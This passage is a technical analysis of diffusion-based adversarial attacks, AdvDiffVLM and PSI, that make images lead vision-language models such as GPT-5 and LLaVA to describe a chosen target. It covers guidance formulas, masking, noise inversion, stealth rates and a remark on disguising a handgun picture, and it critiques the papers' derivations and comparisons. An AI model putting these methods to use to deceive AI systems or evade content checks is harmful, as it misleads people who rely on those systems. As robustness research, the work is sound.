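$$g_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\nabla_{x_t}\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\cos\big(F_i(x_t),F_i(x_{tar})\big),\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big),\qquad \tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g_t$$

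The minus sign in the second formula comes from the usual guidance rule. Guo and colleagues print different signs, and the difference is discussed in a separate section below.

The problem statement limits the distance between the source and the attack image, but no step of the algorithm measures that distance. Instead, the shallow start, the mask and the clipping limit the change. Clipping resembles a pixel cap in that it keeps only the sign of raw gradient values larger than 0.0025 in magnitude, as many bounded attacks do, but it leaves smaller values unchanged.

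The largest push on any value is $s\delta=35\times0.0025=0.0875$, before the factor $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ shrinks it further. DDIM multiplies each change in the predicted noise by roughly the amount of noise that the step removes, so one can add up the pushes over a whole pass. For many small steps, the most that guidance can directly move any value of the final latent is

$$s\,\delta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}}-1\right)$$

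Suppose the noised source is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. Then the bracket is 0.25 and the limit is about 0.022, which is small next to latent values that are mostly of order 1. The limit leaves out the indirect effect, which is probably larger. A hint of frosting in the latent changes the network's later noise predictions, and removing the predicted noise can bring out more frosting.

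The factor $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ also falls from 0.44 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.81$ to 0.1 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$, so the guidance is strongest at the start of a pass and nearly gone at the end. In AdvDiffuser, the late changes reach the picture almost intact. This fits Guo and colleagues' description of their own changes as semantic and AdvDiffuser's as high-frequency noise.

They varied the settings one at a time, with a single pass. Raising $s$, $\delta$ or $t^*$ made the victim models' answers more like the target caption but made the images look worse. Raising the mask's patch size $k$ did the opposite. They picked the values by trial.

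### Four encoders and their weights

A gradient from a single encoder transfers badly. In an early version of the paper, *Efficiently Adversarial Examples Generation for Visual-Language Models under Targeted Transfer Scenarios* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA named the target's main object for 6% of the images after one pass guided by ViT-B/32 alone. Using four encoders raised this to 53% with equal weights and 70% with adaptive weights. The corresponding figures for BLIP-2 were 1%, 34% and 50%.

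The adaptive weights are meant to keep the four similarities rising together. Let $L_i(t)$ be the cosine similarity on encoder $i$ at step $t$. The step number counts down during denoising, so $t+1$ is the step just taken and $t+2$ the one before it. The attack compares the two and sets

$$r_i=\frac{L_i(t+1)}{L_i(t+2)},\qquad w_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{\tau r_j}}{4\,e^{\tau r_i}}$$

where $\tau$ is a number that Guo and colleagues call the temperature and set to 2. An encoder whose similarity has just risen quickly has a high ratio $r_i$ and gets a low weight. At the first two steps there is no ratio to compute yet, and all weights are 1.

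Take just two encoders, so that the 4 becomes a 2. On the first the similarity rose by a tenth, giving a ratio of 1.10, and on the second it stayed put, giving 1.00. With $\tau=2$ the exponentials are $e^{2.2}\approx9.03$ and $e^{2.0}\approx7.39$, and their average is 8.21. The weights are therefore

$$w_1=\frac{8.21}{9.03}\approx0.91,\qquad w_2=\frac{8.21}{7.39}\approx1.11$$

and the next push leans slightly towards the encoder that is lagging. With four encoders no weight can fall below a quarter, because each encoder's own exponential is part of the sum. The weight of a lagging encoder has no upper limit.

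Guo and colleagues write that a larger $\tau$ brings all the weights close to 1, but in their formula it pushes the weights apart. With $\tau=10$, the two weights in the example become 0.68 and 1.86, while a $\tau$ near zero makes them equal. Their statement would be right if $\tau$ divided the ratio, as a temperature normally does; $\tau=2$ would then give 0.98 and 1.03. Either the formula or the statement is wrong, and a reader who followed the statement when tuning the attack with this formula would adjust $\tau$ in the wrong direction.

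It is also unclear why the adaptive weights help as much as they seem to. Suppose the similarity on one encoder climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 over 40 steps, which would be a large gain. The average ratio between successive steps is then only about 1.012, and if a second encoder doesn't improve at all, the two weights are 0.99 and 1.01. A one per cent correction seems too small to raise success on LLaVA from 53% to 70%. The ratios may vary much more than this from step to step, since the attack copies in freshly noised patches each time. The adaptive weights may also have made the total gradient larger, as well as changing the balance between encoders. The equal-weights images stayed closer to the source (LPIPS 0.183, against 0.236 with adaptive weights), which is consistent with a smaller gradient. For example, if the equal-weights version averaged the four similarities while the adaptive version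 summed them with weights near 1, the adaptive version's raw gradient would be about four times as large. The ablation is therefore much stronger evidence for using several encoders than for weighting them this way.

### The mask

According to Guo and colleagues, obvious features of the target appear in particular areas of the image when no mask is used. The mask is meant to spread them out. It starts from GradCAM, which computes the same kind of heat map that AdvDiffuser uses. The attacker needs a classifier and the photograph's correct label to compute it, but neither is hard to get for an ordinary photograph.

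Guo and colleagues think AdvDiffuser's way of protecting the subject, which Chen and colleagues call adversarial inpainting, restricts changes to the image too much for an attack on a VLM. The attacker has to make the VLM leave the seagull out of its description, and a mask that protects the seagull makes that harder.

In AdvDiffVLM the heat map only sets the odds. The attack clips its values to between 0.3 and 0.7, rescales them into probabilities and draws one location at random. It then sets the mask $m$ to 1 on a square of 8 by 8 around that location and to 0 elsewhere, and mixes

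$$x_t^{mix}=m\odot x_t^{src}+(1-m)\odot x_t$$

where $x_t^{src}$ is the freshly noised source and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. Inside the square the attack latent goes back to the source, and outside it nothing changes. The clipping means that the most important location is at most $0.7/0.3\approx2.3$ times as likely to be the one drawn as the least important. The seagull therefore gets restored more often than the sand, but no part of the picture is closed to change.

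How much the mask restores depends on the size of the array it is applied to. On a 64 by 64 latent, an 8 by 8 square covers 1.6% of the locations. Over 40 steps, a location with average odds has about a 47% chance of being inside the square at least once. On a full 224 by 224 pixel picture, the same square would cover 0.13%, and the mask would have little effect.

Guo and colleagues compared six clipping ranges. With the full range from 0 to 1, the sampling follows the heat map closely, and some locations might never go back to the source. A narrow range such as 0.4 to 0.6 makes the sampling almost uniform, with odds of at most 1.5 to 1. They chose 0.3 to 0.7 as the best compromise between image quality and transferability. The choice of heat map made almost no difference, with four methods scoring within 0.001 of one another.

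In the early version, Guo and colleagues reported that adding the mask lowered the success rate from 73% to 70% on LLaVA and from 55% to 50% on BLIP-2, but improved the images' scores on all four quality measures.

The printed algorithm computes the mixed latent $x_t^{mix}$ but never uses it, because both the noise prediction and the gradient take the unmixed latent as input. If the method were implemented this way, the mask would have no effect. But in the running text the diffusion model receives the mixed latent, and the mask did change the results, so the text is presumably closer to what Guo and colleagues ran.

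### Ten passes

After each pass, the attacker takes the finished attack image as the new source, noises it a fifth of the way and denoises it with guidance. Guo and colleagues do this ten times. When they tried one to twelve passes, transfer kept improving, but by less and less. The gains levelled off after six passes on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, eight on Img2LLM and ten on LLaVA.

In the first pass, the mask copies in squares from the photograph. From the second pass on, it copies them from the previous pass's output, which already has some cake in it. Passes two to ten never use the original photograph, so errors and traces of the target can build up. The direct push can also add up across passes, to ten times the 0.022 in the example above if every push points the same way. But each new pass also noises and denoises the previous result, much as purification does. This removes fragile changes,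 which should favour broad changes over fine ones.

The number of denoising steps per pass is uncertain. Guo and colleagues explained in the early version that $t^*=0.2$ means noising for 0.2 times the 200 steps of the DDIM schedule, which gives 40 steps per pass and 400 over ten passes. But in the final paper's comparison of convergence speed, ten passes correspond to 200 iterations, or 20 steps per pass. The running times don't resolve the discrepancy, because a pass took about as long in both versions, with one pass taking 15 seconds in the early version and ten taking 139 seconds in the final one.

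The paper claims that AdvDiffVLM converges in fewer iterations than bounded attacks, which needed 300. This holds if the total is 200 iterations but not if it is 400. In seconds per image, AdvDiffVLM is much faster than the strongest bounded attacks in the comparison but slower than the quickest ones. The strength of the attack depends less on the number of steps, since the limit on the direct push in one pass doesn't involve that number.

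### The sign of the guidance term

Guo and colleagues derive the guidance from Bayes' rule, as others do, but they end up with the opposite sign. They start from the probability $p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ of the next, slightly cleaner latent, given the current latent and the condition $c$ that the victim gives the target answer. Bayes' rule turns the gradient of its logarithm into three terms:

$$\nabla\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\nabla\log p(c\mid x_{t-1},x_t)+\nabla\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)-\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

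In their derivation $\nabla$ means the gradient with respect to $x_t$, the current latent. With that choice the first term drops out. The current latent is just a noisier copy of the next one, and the noise doesn't depend on the target, so once $x_{t-1}$ is given, $x_t$ adds no information about $c$. What remains is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

with a minus sign in front of the guidance.

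The algebra up to this point is right, but this is not the gradient that a sampler needs. At a denoising step the current latent is given, and the question is where the next one should go. The gradient therefore has to be with respect to $x_{t-1}$. Now the third term drops out, because it doesn't contain $x_{t-1}$, and the first one stays:

$$\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)+\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p(c\mid x_{t-1})$$

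The sign is a plus, as in standard classifier guidance.

In the next line, Guo and colleagues make a second slip by replacing $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ with the ordinary score, $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. These quantities differ, because the original gradient is zero whenever $x_{t-1}$ is exactly at the mean of its bell curve, whatever the predicted noise is.

With the cosine similarity in place of the probability, their guided score is

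$$-\left(\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\cos\big(F(x_t),F(x_{tar})\big)\right)$$

and converting this back into noise gives $\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta+s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla\cos$, with a plus where the usual rule has a minus. A single value of the latent is enough to see the effect. Let it be 0.5, let the predicted noise be 0.2 and let $\bar\alpha_t=0.81$. Without guidance the estimate of the clean value is 0.459. Suppose that raising this value would raise the similarity to the cake, and that the scaled push has its maximum size of 0.0875. The usual rule moves the estimate up to 0.477. The printed formula moves it down to 0.440, away from the cake.

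In the algorithm as printed, the score is $\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}+s\,g_t$, without the leading minus, so this time the guidance has the right sign but the noise has the wrong one. The next latent is then $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times this score, which equals $-\epsilon_\theta-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,g_t$. The current latent doesn't appear in that expression, so the rule discards the image at every step and could not generate a recognizable picture. Guo and colleagues report using a DDIM sampler, so the algorithm's last line is most likely a garbled version of the altered noise that goes into the sampler.

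In the experiments, the attack must have pushed towards the target, because LLaVA named the target's main object for 91.2% of the final images, and a larger $s$ made the victim models' answers more like the target caption. With the sign in the formula, a larger $s$ should have made them less alike. The code may take the gradient of a loss to be minimised, such as the negative of the similarity, as is conventional in programming. The printed plus sign would then be correct. The derivation is wrong as it stands, but the results don't depend on it, because ordinary classifier guidance justifies the same method with the right sign.

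Guo and colleagues also use the derivation to compare their method with AdvDiffuser. They say that changing the score integrates the gradient "perfectly" into the denoising, whereas a change to the latent gets weakened on the way. In a DDIM step, however, a change to the predicted noise is equivalent to a change to the next latent, scaled by a known number, so later steps can weaken it like any other change. AdvDiffuser also differs in its inner loop, its start from pure noise and its mask, and any of these might explain why it did worse against VLMs.

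### What the encoder receives

In all these formulas the CLIP encoder takes $x_t$ as its input, which is odd partly because $x_t$ is noisy. Standard classifier guidance uses a classifier trained on images at every noise level, so its gradients are meaningful in the middle of the process. CLIP was trained on ordinary images, and its features for a noisy image probably differ noticeably from those for the clean version. Part of the rise in similarity during a pass may therefore come from the image getting cleaner, regardless of its content. The shallow start helps, because the subject should still be recognisable a fifth of the way into the schedule, and this may be one reason why $t^*$ has to stay small.

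The second problem is that Guo and colleagues say their generator is a latent diffusion model. Its $x_t$ is a compressed code, which an image encoder can't use. The attack must therefore decode it into pixels and backpropagate through the decoder, but the formulas don't include a decoder. A common solution to both problems is to estimate the clean image $\hat x_0$ at each step, decode the estimate and give CLIP the result. The picture is then blurry early in the pass but free of noise. Giving CLIP the decoded noisy latent would take less computation but produce a rougher gradient.

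The choice matters most at the start of each pass, where the noise is heaviest and the guidance is strongest. Guo and colleagues blame the weak results with one encoder on a score estimate that "deviates significantly from the true score", and noisy inputs would be one source of such errors. If each encoder responds to the noise differently, summing four gradients should cancel some of the error. This may partly explain the jump from 6% to 53% on LLaVA when they went from one encoder to four.

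## Small pushes at every step with a changing target: PSI

PSI keeps much of AdvDiffVLM's method. It starts a fifth of the way into the noise schedule, leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged and takes one clipped CLIP gradient at every denoising step. But AdvDiffVLM compares the whole attack image with the whole target image, whereas PSI compares a part of one with a part of the other and changes the parts from step to step. PSI also needs only one pass and no heat-map mask, because the noise terms in its denoising steps come from the source photograph and keep the attack image close to it.

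### The joint objective

When Yao and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity on the surrogate during several attacks, the values for AttackVLM and AdvDiffVLM shot up early and settled at an extremely high level. They took this as a sign of overfitting to the surrogate, and they multiply the similarity term by a second one:

$$L_{joint}=p_F\big(f_{tar}\mid x_{adv}\big)\cdot p_D(x_{adv})$$

Here $f_{tar}=F(x_{tar})$ is the feature vector of the target image, and $p_F$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to that vector given the attack image. In practice, cosine similarity replaces this probability. The second factor, $p_D$, is the probability density of natural images.

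The argument for the second factor is that CLIP and the victim were trained on similar large collections of captioned images, so they should respond alike to ordinary pictures. If CLIP matches an ordinary picture to the target, the victim should too.

Taken to its limit, this argument implies that no attack is possible. Two good models agree on natural pictures largely because both are right about them, so a natural picture that both match to a horse is probably a picture of a horse. An adversarial image has to be at least slightly unnatural or show a little of the target, and PSI's images seem to do the latter. When Yao and colleagues amplified the changes PSI had made to a photograph of shoes, with a giraffe as the target, giraffe-like patterns appeared on the shoes.

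They also tested whether natural images transfer better. They scored the images from the older attacks with PRO, a method for detecting pictures unlike a model's training data. PRO searches for the small change that most reduces a classifier's confidence, and the score is the confidence that remains. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which another language model judged that GPT-5's description matched the target's. The average ASR on GPT-5 was 14.7% for images with scores below 0.3, 36.2% for scores from 0.3 to 0.6, and 52.3% for higher scores.

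The trend is clear, but PRO may not be measuring naturalness here. The classifier ran on the surrogate's own features, and its confidence should also be high when an image contains strong, stable features of the target, so a high score could mean a strong attack. The three groups also mix images from different attacks, and the top group may consist mostly of images from the most successful ones.

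Yao and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) for the link between naturalness and transfer, but its hypothesis is narrower. It proposes that a targeted attack transfers when it moves the image into the distribution of the target class. For the piano, that means making the picture more like pictures of horses rather than more like natural pictures in general.

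By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to the probability of an image given the target's features. Following the gradient of its logarithm is therefore classifier guidance, as in AdvDiffVLM. So PSI differs from AdvDiffVLM more in how it measures similarity and where its noise comes from than in its objective.

PSI describes adversarial images as samples from a product of two distributions, neither of which depends on the source photograph. An image that maximised this product would look something like the target image. The source influences the result only through the starting latent and the noise terms. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) also describes adversarial images as samples from a product of two distributions, but one of them represents closeness to the original image.

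### Why denoising stands in for naturalness

Nobody can compute the second factor, but the attack needs only its gradient, the score, which the diffusion model supplies. Yao and colleagues write the mean $\mu$ of a denoising step (the step without its random part) as

$$\mu(x_t,t)\approx x_t+\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_D(x_t)$$

so each step climbs the second factor with step size $\sigma_t^2$. Strictly, the density in this formula belongs to photographs with noise of level $t$ mixed in, and it approaches the density of clean photographs only near the end.

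Images with a high density can look unnatural, however. A model's own density can be estimated during sampling, although that doesn't give the true density of natural images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density, and found blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, even though the training sets contained no cartoons. When they blurred photographs of faces, more blur always meant a higher density. Over 1,344 such images, the density estimate had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, measured by compressed file size.

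To find these images, Karczewski and colleagues ran the denoising steps without the random term, so the sampler only moved toward higher probability. A normal sampler also adds noise at each step, and the balance between the two produces ordinary-looking pictures. PSI keeps a noise term in every step, so its images shouldn't turn into cartoons. But this means that "more probable under the diffusion model" only loosely describes what its denoising achieves, and is a poor definition of naturalness.

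### One step of the attack

Yao and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 2.1 and three CLIP encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-g/14), whose similarities they average with equal weights. At each step $t$, counting down from $t^*$ to 1, PSI does the following:

1. SAM, a model that outlines the objects in a picture, picks out a salient object in the target image. Call its bounding box $o_t$.
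2. PSI crops the target image to a region $r_t$ between that box and the full picture. It moves each edge of the box outwards by the fraction $1-t/t^*$ of the distance to the picture's edge.
3. The diffusion model computes the mean $\mu(x_t,t)$. PSI draws a size factor between 0.4 and 0.9 and cuts four random regions of that size out of $\mu$.
4. It compares the CLIP features of each region with those of $r_t$ and keeps the most similar region, $a_t$.
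5. It takes the gradient of that similarity with respect to $\mu$, clips it and multiplies it by the guidance scale, which gives the push $u_t$.
6. It adds the push and a stored noise term $\hat\epsilon_t$ to the mean.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$u_t=\gamma\cdot\mathrm{clip}\Big(\nabla_{\mu}\cos\big(F(a_t),F(r_t)\big),-\delta,\,\delta\Big),\qquad x_{t-1}=\mu(x_t,t)+\sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon_t+u_t$$

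with $\gamma=20$ and $\delta=0.0025$.

Suppose the target image is 512 pixels wide and the horse fills columns 200 to 400. At the first step, the crop contains only the horse. Halfway through, it runs from column 100 to 456, and by the end it covers nearly the whole image.

The gradient is zero outside $a_t$, so each push changes only the chosen region. PSI differentiates with respect to the diffusion network's output, so it doesn't have to backpropagate through the network, whereas DiffAttack's search backpropagates through every denoising step. Like AdvDiffVLM's formulas, PSI's leave out the decoder.

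### A cap on every push

Each push can change any value in the latent by at most $20\times0.0025=0.05$. This "unrestricted" attack therefore has an $\ell_\infty$ cap on how much each step changes the latent, but no cap on how much the final pixels change.

The cap on a single push does little to limit the result. Yao and colleagues report similarities after 100 and 200 steps, which suggests that the attack makes 200 pushes, a fifth of a 1,000-step schedule. If all of them pointed the same way, they would add up to 10, in a latent whose values are mostly of order 1. The total should not get this large, because denoising removes part of each push and the chosen region keeps moving, but the cap would allow it. AdvDiffVLM has a much tighter limit. In the earlier example, its direct push could add up to only about 0.022 per pass, or 0.22 over ten passes.

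The difference comes from where the two methods add the gradient. AdvDiffVLM adds it to the predicted noise, so the push is scaled down along with the small amount of noise each step removes. PSI adds it directly to the next latent, with the same scale at every step.

A change to the latent also spreads when the decoder turns it into a picture. The version of Stable Diffusion used in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2023) turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, into an array of 64 by 64 locations with four values each. The latent has 48 times fewer numbers, and each location has to account for a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A push of 0.05 in the latent therefore has no fixed equivalent in pixels.

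When Yao and colleagues varied the settings, the depth $t^*$ mattered most and the clipping threshold mattered relatively little. That would make sense if most gradient values were already below the threshold. A larger guidance scale steadily raised the share of stealthy successes on the open model MiniGPT-4, but too large a scale lowered it on GPT-5.

### Why the target changes

PSI starts with a single object because CLIP has trouble with pictures of several objects and tends to mix up their features. Yao and colleagues tested this with M-Attack, a bounded attack from 2025 that matches random crops of the attack image with random crops of the target. On GPT-5, it succeeded for 73.8% of the images when the target was a full picture, 76.2% when it was a crop halfway between the picture and its main object, and 81.4% when it was the main object alone.

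This supports using simple targets, but PSI goes from a simple target to a complex one, and the test doesn't show whether that order helps. Yao and colleagues grow the crop because the attacker has to match the whole given image, background included, and they argue that an early match on the main object makes the rest easier. That is plausible, but a run that kept the crop fixed on the object, or went through the crops in reverse, would have tested it directly. Their ablation instead replaces all the changing crops with the fixed whole-image objective, which removes most of PSI's success.

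Choosing the most similar of four regions of the attack image at each step, instead of a random region, raised the similarity between the full attack image and the full target on the surrogate from 0.67 to 0.75 after 100 steps and from 0.79 to 0.82 after 200. So the selection mainly speeds up the early part of the attack, and random choice nearly catches up by the end.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a further drawback of random crops. In M-Attack, the gradients of successive steps are nearly at right angles, so the pushes mostly fail to reinforce one another. The paper attributes this partly to vision transformers, whose gradients change sharply when the crop shifts a little, and partly to the different roles of the source and target crops. PSI's target crop grows smoothly and its source region is never the worst of the four,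 which should make successive gradients more alike, though Yao and colleagues didn't measure this.

The range of region sizes matters less. Allowing regions down to 0.2 of the full size lowered the ASR on GPT-5 from 78.6% to 75.2%, and raising the minimum to 0.6 gave 76.4%.

### Noise terms from the photograph

PSI gets its stored noise terms by DDPM inversion, using the version from Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues. The attacker makes a noisy copy $\hat x_t$ of the photograph at every noise level, then solves for the term $\hat\epsilon_t$ that leads from each copy to the next.

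The effect on an attacked latent is easiest to see by subtraction. The recorded copies satisfy $\hat x_{t-1}=\mu(\hat x_t,t)+\sigma_t\hat\epsilon_t$, and the attacked latent follows the same rule with a push added. The noise term is the same in both and cancels:

$$x_{t-1}=\hat x_{t-1}+\big[\mu(x_t,t)-\mu(\hat x_t,t)\big]+u_t$$

Each new latent is the sum of the recorded noisy version of the photograph at that noise level, what remains of the earlier pushes after denoising, and the new push. Without pushes, the bracketed term is zero and the process reconstructs the photograph.

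The same subtraction works for DDIM, which has no noise terms, if the recorded path is the one that DDIM follows without any pushes. The two samplers differ in how quickly old pushes fade. Suppose the network doesn't accept a push as part of the picture, so that its estimate of the clean image stays the same. As the latent goes from noise level $t$ down to a lower level $s$, the fraction of the push that remains is

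$$\text{DDIM: }\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_s}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\qquad\qquad\text{with noise terms: }\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_s}}\;\frac{1-\bar\alpha_s}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Between $\bar\alpha_t=0.81$ and $\bar\alpha_s=0.99$, DDIM keeps 23% of a push that leaves the network's estimate of the clean image unchanged, while PSI's sampler, which includes noise terms, keeps 5%. A push that changes this estimate can survive with either sampler. PSI's sampler therefore removes most of any change that the diffusion model doesn't treat as image content, which brings the image back toward the photograph.

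In ordinary diffusion, neighbouring noise levels share most of their noise. For these copies, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues instead draw the noise independently for each level, which puts neighbouring copies further apart and makes the stored terms larger. Consecutive terms also tend to point in opposite directions. They say this "imprints" the image more strongly onto the noise.

They showed the benefit in image editing. When they changed the text prompt, the layout of the picture also changed if they kept the noise terms of ordinary sampling, but not if they used the independently drawn noise. Adding their inversion to an existing method for edits such as turning a cat into a dog reduced the LPIPS distance to the original from 0.35 to 0.27, with the same share of edits matching the new text. Their text edits usually started at a depth of 64 steps in a 100-step schedule, while PSI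 starts at a fifth of its schedule, so PSI should preserve the source more easily.

*SCA* (2024), an earlier attack on classifiers, used the same inversion for two reasons. A small change to a latent can alter the final picture considerably, and approximate inversion makes it hard to find the clean picture's latent.

Yao and colleagues ran PSI with and without the stored noise terms on GPT-5. They also report a stealthy attack success rate (S-ASR), which counts only successes where the victim's answer doesn't mention anything like noise, an overlay or tampering.

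| | ASR on GPT-5 | S-ASR on GPT-5 | LPIPS | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 78.6% | 62.8% | 0.192 | 22.14 |
| Without source-based noise | 81.0% | 57.0% | 0.241 | 23.6 |

Tying the picture to the source lowers ASR by 2.4 points, but it also cuts the share of successful attacks that GPT-5 flags as odd from about 30% to 20%. BRISQUE, a quality score computed from one image alone and sensitive to noise and blur (lower is better), hardly changes. So the diffusion model keeps the picture clean either way, but the stored noise keeps it similar to the photograph. Without the stored noise, PSI's LPIPS is worse than that of the closest bounded attack in the same tests, at 0.209.

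### Does spreading the push help?

ACA changes one latent at the start, while PSI pushes at every step. Yao and colleagues offer a short proof that "uniformly spreading small perturbations" is better. Let $|u_t|$ be the size of the push at step $t$, and let $a_t$ be how much a push at that step adds to the final similarity. The total gain is roughly $\sum_t a_t|u_t|$. The loss of naturalness grows with the square of each push, as $\sum_t w_t|u_t|^2$, where $w_t$ is the cost at step $t$. For a fixed gain $S$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

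$$\sum_t w_t|u_t|^2\;\ge\;\frac{S^2}{\sum_t a_t^2/w_t}$$

with equality only when $|u_t|$ is proportional to $a_t/w_t$.

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The best pushes are proportional to $a_t/w_t$, so they are equal only if that ratio is the same at every step. Suppose there are two steps with $a=(1,\,0.1)$ and $w=(1,\,1)$, and the total gain must be 1. Equal pushes must each be $1/1.1\approx0.909$, so the weighted sum of squared pushes is $2\times0.909^2\approx1.65$. A single push of 1 at the first step gives a sum of 1. The best split, 0.990 at the first step and 0.099 at the second, gives 0.990, so here the single push is nearly optimal and equal pushes are much worse.

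The claim is easier to defend with many steps. If all the $w_t$ are the same, equal pushes beat the best single push whenever the average $a_t$ is more than $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the largest, where $T$ is the number of steps. For two steps the threshold is 71%, and the example above reaches only 55%. For 200 steps it is 7%. Spreading the push would then do worse only if nearly all the effect came from a handful of steps, but Yao and colleagues measured neither $a_t$ nor $w_t$.

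The squared cost is also questionable because it assumes that the score is close to zero where PSI pushes. A denoising step moves the latent by $\sigma_t^2$ times the score, so denoising would hardly do anything if that were true. The assumption does hold for the Gaussian that the sampler draws the next latent from, because its peak is at $\mu$. A push of size $|u_t|$ away from the peak lowers the log probability by $|u_t|^2/2\sigma_t^2$, which makes $w_t=1/2\sigma_t^2$. The best push is then proportional to $a_t\sigma_t^2$ and gets smaller as the noise does.

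Ordinary classifier guidance has this same factor of $\sigma_t^2$, but PSI leaves it out. By the reasoning in PSI's proof, the method probably pushes too hard in the late steps, unless late pushes are much more effective than early ones. They may be, since fewer denoising steps remain to weaken them.

The experiment is better evidence than the proof. Yao and colleagues compared PSI with a version that pushes only at the starting depth, following ACA's pattern, at about the same level of visible change. The single-depth version reached a similarity of 0.70 on the surrogate and an ASR of 57.2% on GPT-5, with an LPIPS of 0.204. PSI reached 0.82 and 78.6%, with an LPIPS of 0.192. The 21-point gap in ASR is large and fits the earlier finding that HAM, which spreads its change over 12 denoising steps, usually did better against classifiers than attacks on a single latent.

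Still, the comparison covers only one alternative, a single push at the noisiest point. Later denoising steps can weaken that push, and CLIP's gradients are probably least reliable there, so a single push near the end might have done better. The changing target may also have put the single-depth version at a disadvantage. If that version kept PSI's crop schedule, its only target was the main object, which would by itself lower its similarity to the full target image.

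### Where PSI fails

PSI transfers the main subject of the target image but not fine details such as texture or material. Yao and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for stealth.

The more serious weakness is plain source images. In their example of a failure, the source is smooth and the target includes a Christmas tree. The attack left clearly visible ring-shaped marks on the smooth surface. GPT-5 did mention a Christmas tree, so the attack succeeded by the ASR rule, but the image no longer looked like an untouched photograph. Elsewhere they say that such cases also fail to convey the target adequately, particularly when it is complex or abstract.

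The amplified picture of the shoes suggests why. PSI made its giraffe patterns mostly on the surface of the shoes, which already had texture, while M-Attack spread its changes over the background too. Any pattern on a blank wall or a clear sky is new, so a viewer notices it. Yao and colleagues conclude that PSI can't stay stealthy on images that are mostly blank. They show only one example and give no failure rate, so it isn't clear how plain a photograph has to be before this becomes a problem. An attacker who can pick any source image can avoid plain ones, but one who needs to disguise a particular picture, such as a handgun on a white background, may not be able to.

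## Whether the higher transfer is a fair comparison

The PSI and AdvDiffVLM teams also claim that their images fool unseen models more often than images built under a pixel cap. Each team supports this with an experiment in which its own attack came first. But when the PSI team retested AdvDiffVLM, the winner in 2024, it came fifth of eight attacks on GPT-5.

### AdvDiffVLM against the bounded attacks of its time

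Guo and colleagues kept much of the comparison equal. The bounded attacks used the same source photographs, target pictures, cosine objective and four CLIP encoders as AdvDiffVLM, and their perturbations were capped at 16/255. The victims were five open models: UniDiffuser, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and Img2LLM, which converts an image to text and passes the text to a language model. An attack succeeded if the victim's description named the main object in the target picture.

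Because UniDiffuser shares an encoder with the surrogates, only the other four victims test transfer. The strongest bounded competitor, SIA-CWA, combines two techniques meant to reduce overfitting to the surrogates. SIA cuts the image into blocks, alters each block separately and averages the gradient over 20 copies made this way. CWA looks for images on which the surrogates agree and whose similarity to the target stays high under small perturbations. In the table of success rates below, "Ens" is a plain bounded attack on the four encoders.

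| | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | Img2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ens (bounded) | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| SIA-Ens (bounded) | 49.6% | 40.4% | 84.7% | 27.0% |
| SIA-CWA (bounded) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 89.5% | 40.6% |
| AdvDiffuser (diffusion) | 10.4% | 9.6% | 27.4% | 14.8% |
| AdvDiffVLM (diffusion) | 66.7% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% |

AdvDiffVLM leads SIA-CWA by 14.9 points on BLIP-2 and by 10.8 points on MiniGPT-4. The paper's text gives the BLIP-2 lead as 10.9 points, which doesn't match its table. On LLaVA the lead is only 1.7 points, less than the standard deviation of either attack over three runs. AdvDiffVLM also took 139 seconds per image, compared with 732 for SIA-CWA.

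The bounded attacks differ from one another far more than the best of them differs from AdvDiffVLM. With the same cap and encoders, going from Ens to SIA-CWA adds 51 points on BLIP-2, while going from there to AdvDiffVLM adds 15. AdvDiffuser, which also uses a diffusion model and has no pixel cap, did much worse than any version of SIA and took 602 seconds. So using a diffusion model and having no pixel cap aren't enough to make an attack transfer well.

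The comparison with SIA-Ens is a good sign for AdvDiffVLM. The two attacks' images were about equally far from their sources, with an LPIPS of 0.293 for AdvDiffVLM and 0.299 for SIA-Ens, but AdvDiffVLM led by 17 points on BLIP-2, 18 on MiniGPT-4, 17 on Img2LLM and 6.5 on LLaVA. If LPIPS is a fair measure of visible change, a larger visible change doesn't explain the lead, at least over SIA-Ens.

Against commercial models the evidence is thin. Guo and colleagues used 100 photographs and compared only two attacks. AdvDiffVLM succeeded for 37% of images on GPT-4V and SIA-CWA for 35%. The standard error of the difference between two such shares is

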